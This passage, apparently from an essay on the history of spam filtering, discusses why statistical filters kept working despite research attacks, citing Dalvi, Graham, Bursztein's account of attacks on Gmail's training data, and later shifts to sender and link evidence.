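This explanation fits the cost calculation for a disguise, which includes the cost of the skilled work needed to find one. A filter can keep working because the people who could beat it are too expensive to hire. The explanation also fits the difference between research and practice. Dalvi and colleagues' attacker, who knew everything about the filter, reduced its recall to zero, while Graham, who received 45 spam messages a day, reported that only about one a week reached his inbox.

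Later events suggest that spammers' lack of skill only partly explains why filters kept working. Bursztein's account of large, organised attempts to mislead Gmail in 2017 and 2018 shows that some spammers learned to attack the training data. Language models have since made convincing disguises easier to produce. If only incompetence had protected filters, one would expect them to fail as these skills became easier to acquire. Microsoft was still detecting large numbers of disguised messages in 2026, though its figures cover only the ones it caught.

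Large providers have also stopped relying on words alone, which makes the original forecast hard to test. Bowers was wrong that nothing else would be left if statistical filters failed, because providers could add evidence about senders and links and keep using learned models. But he may have been right that a filter would fail if it only counted words and never changed.
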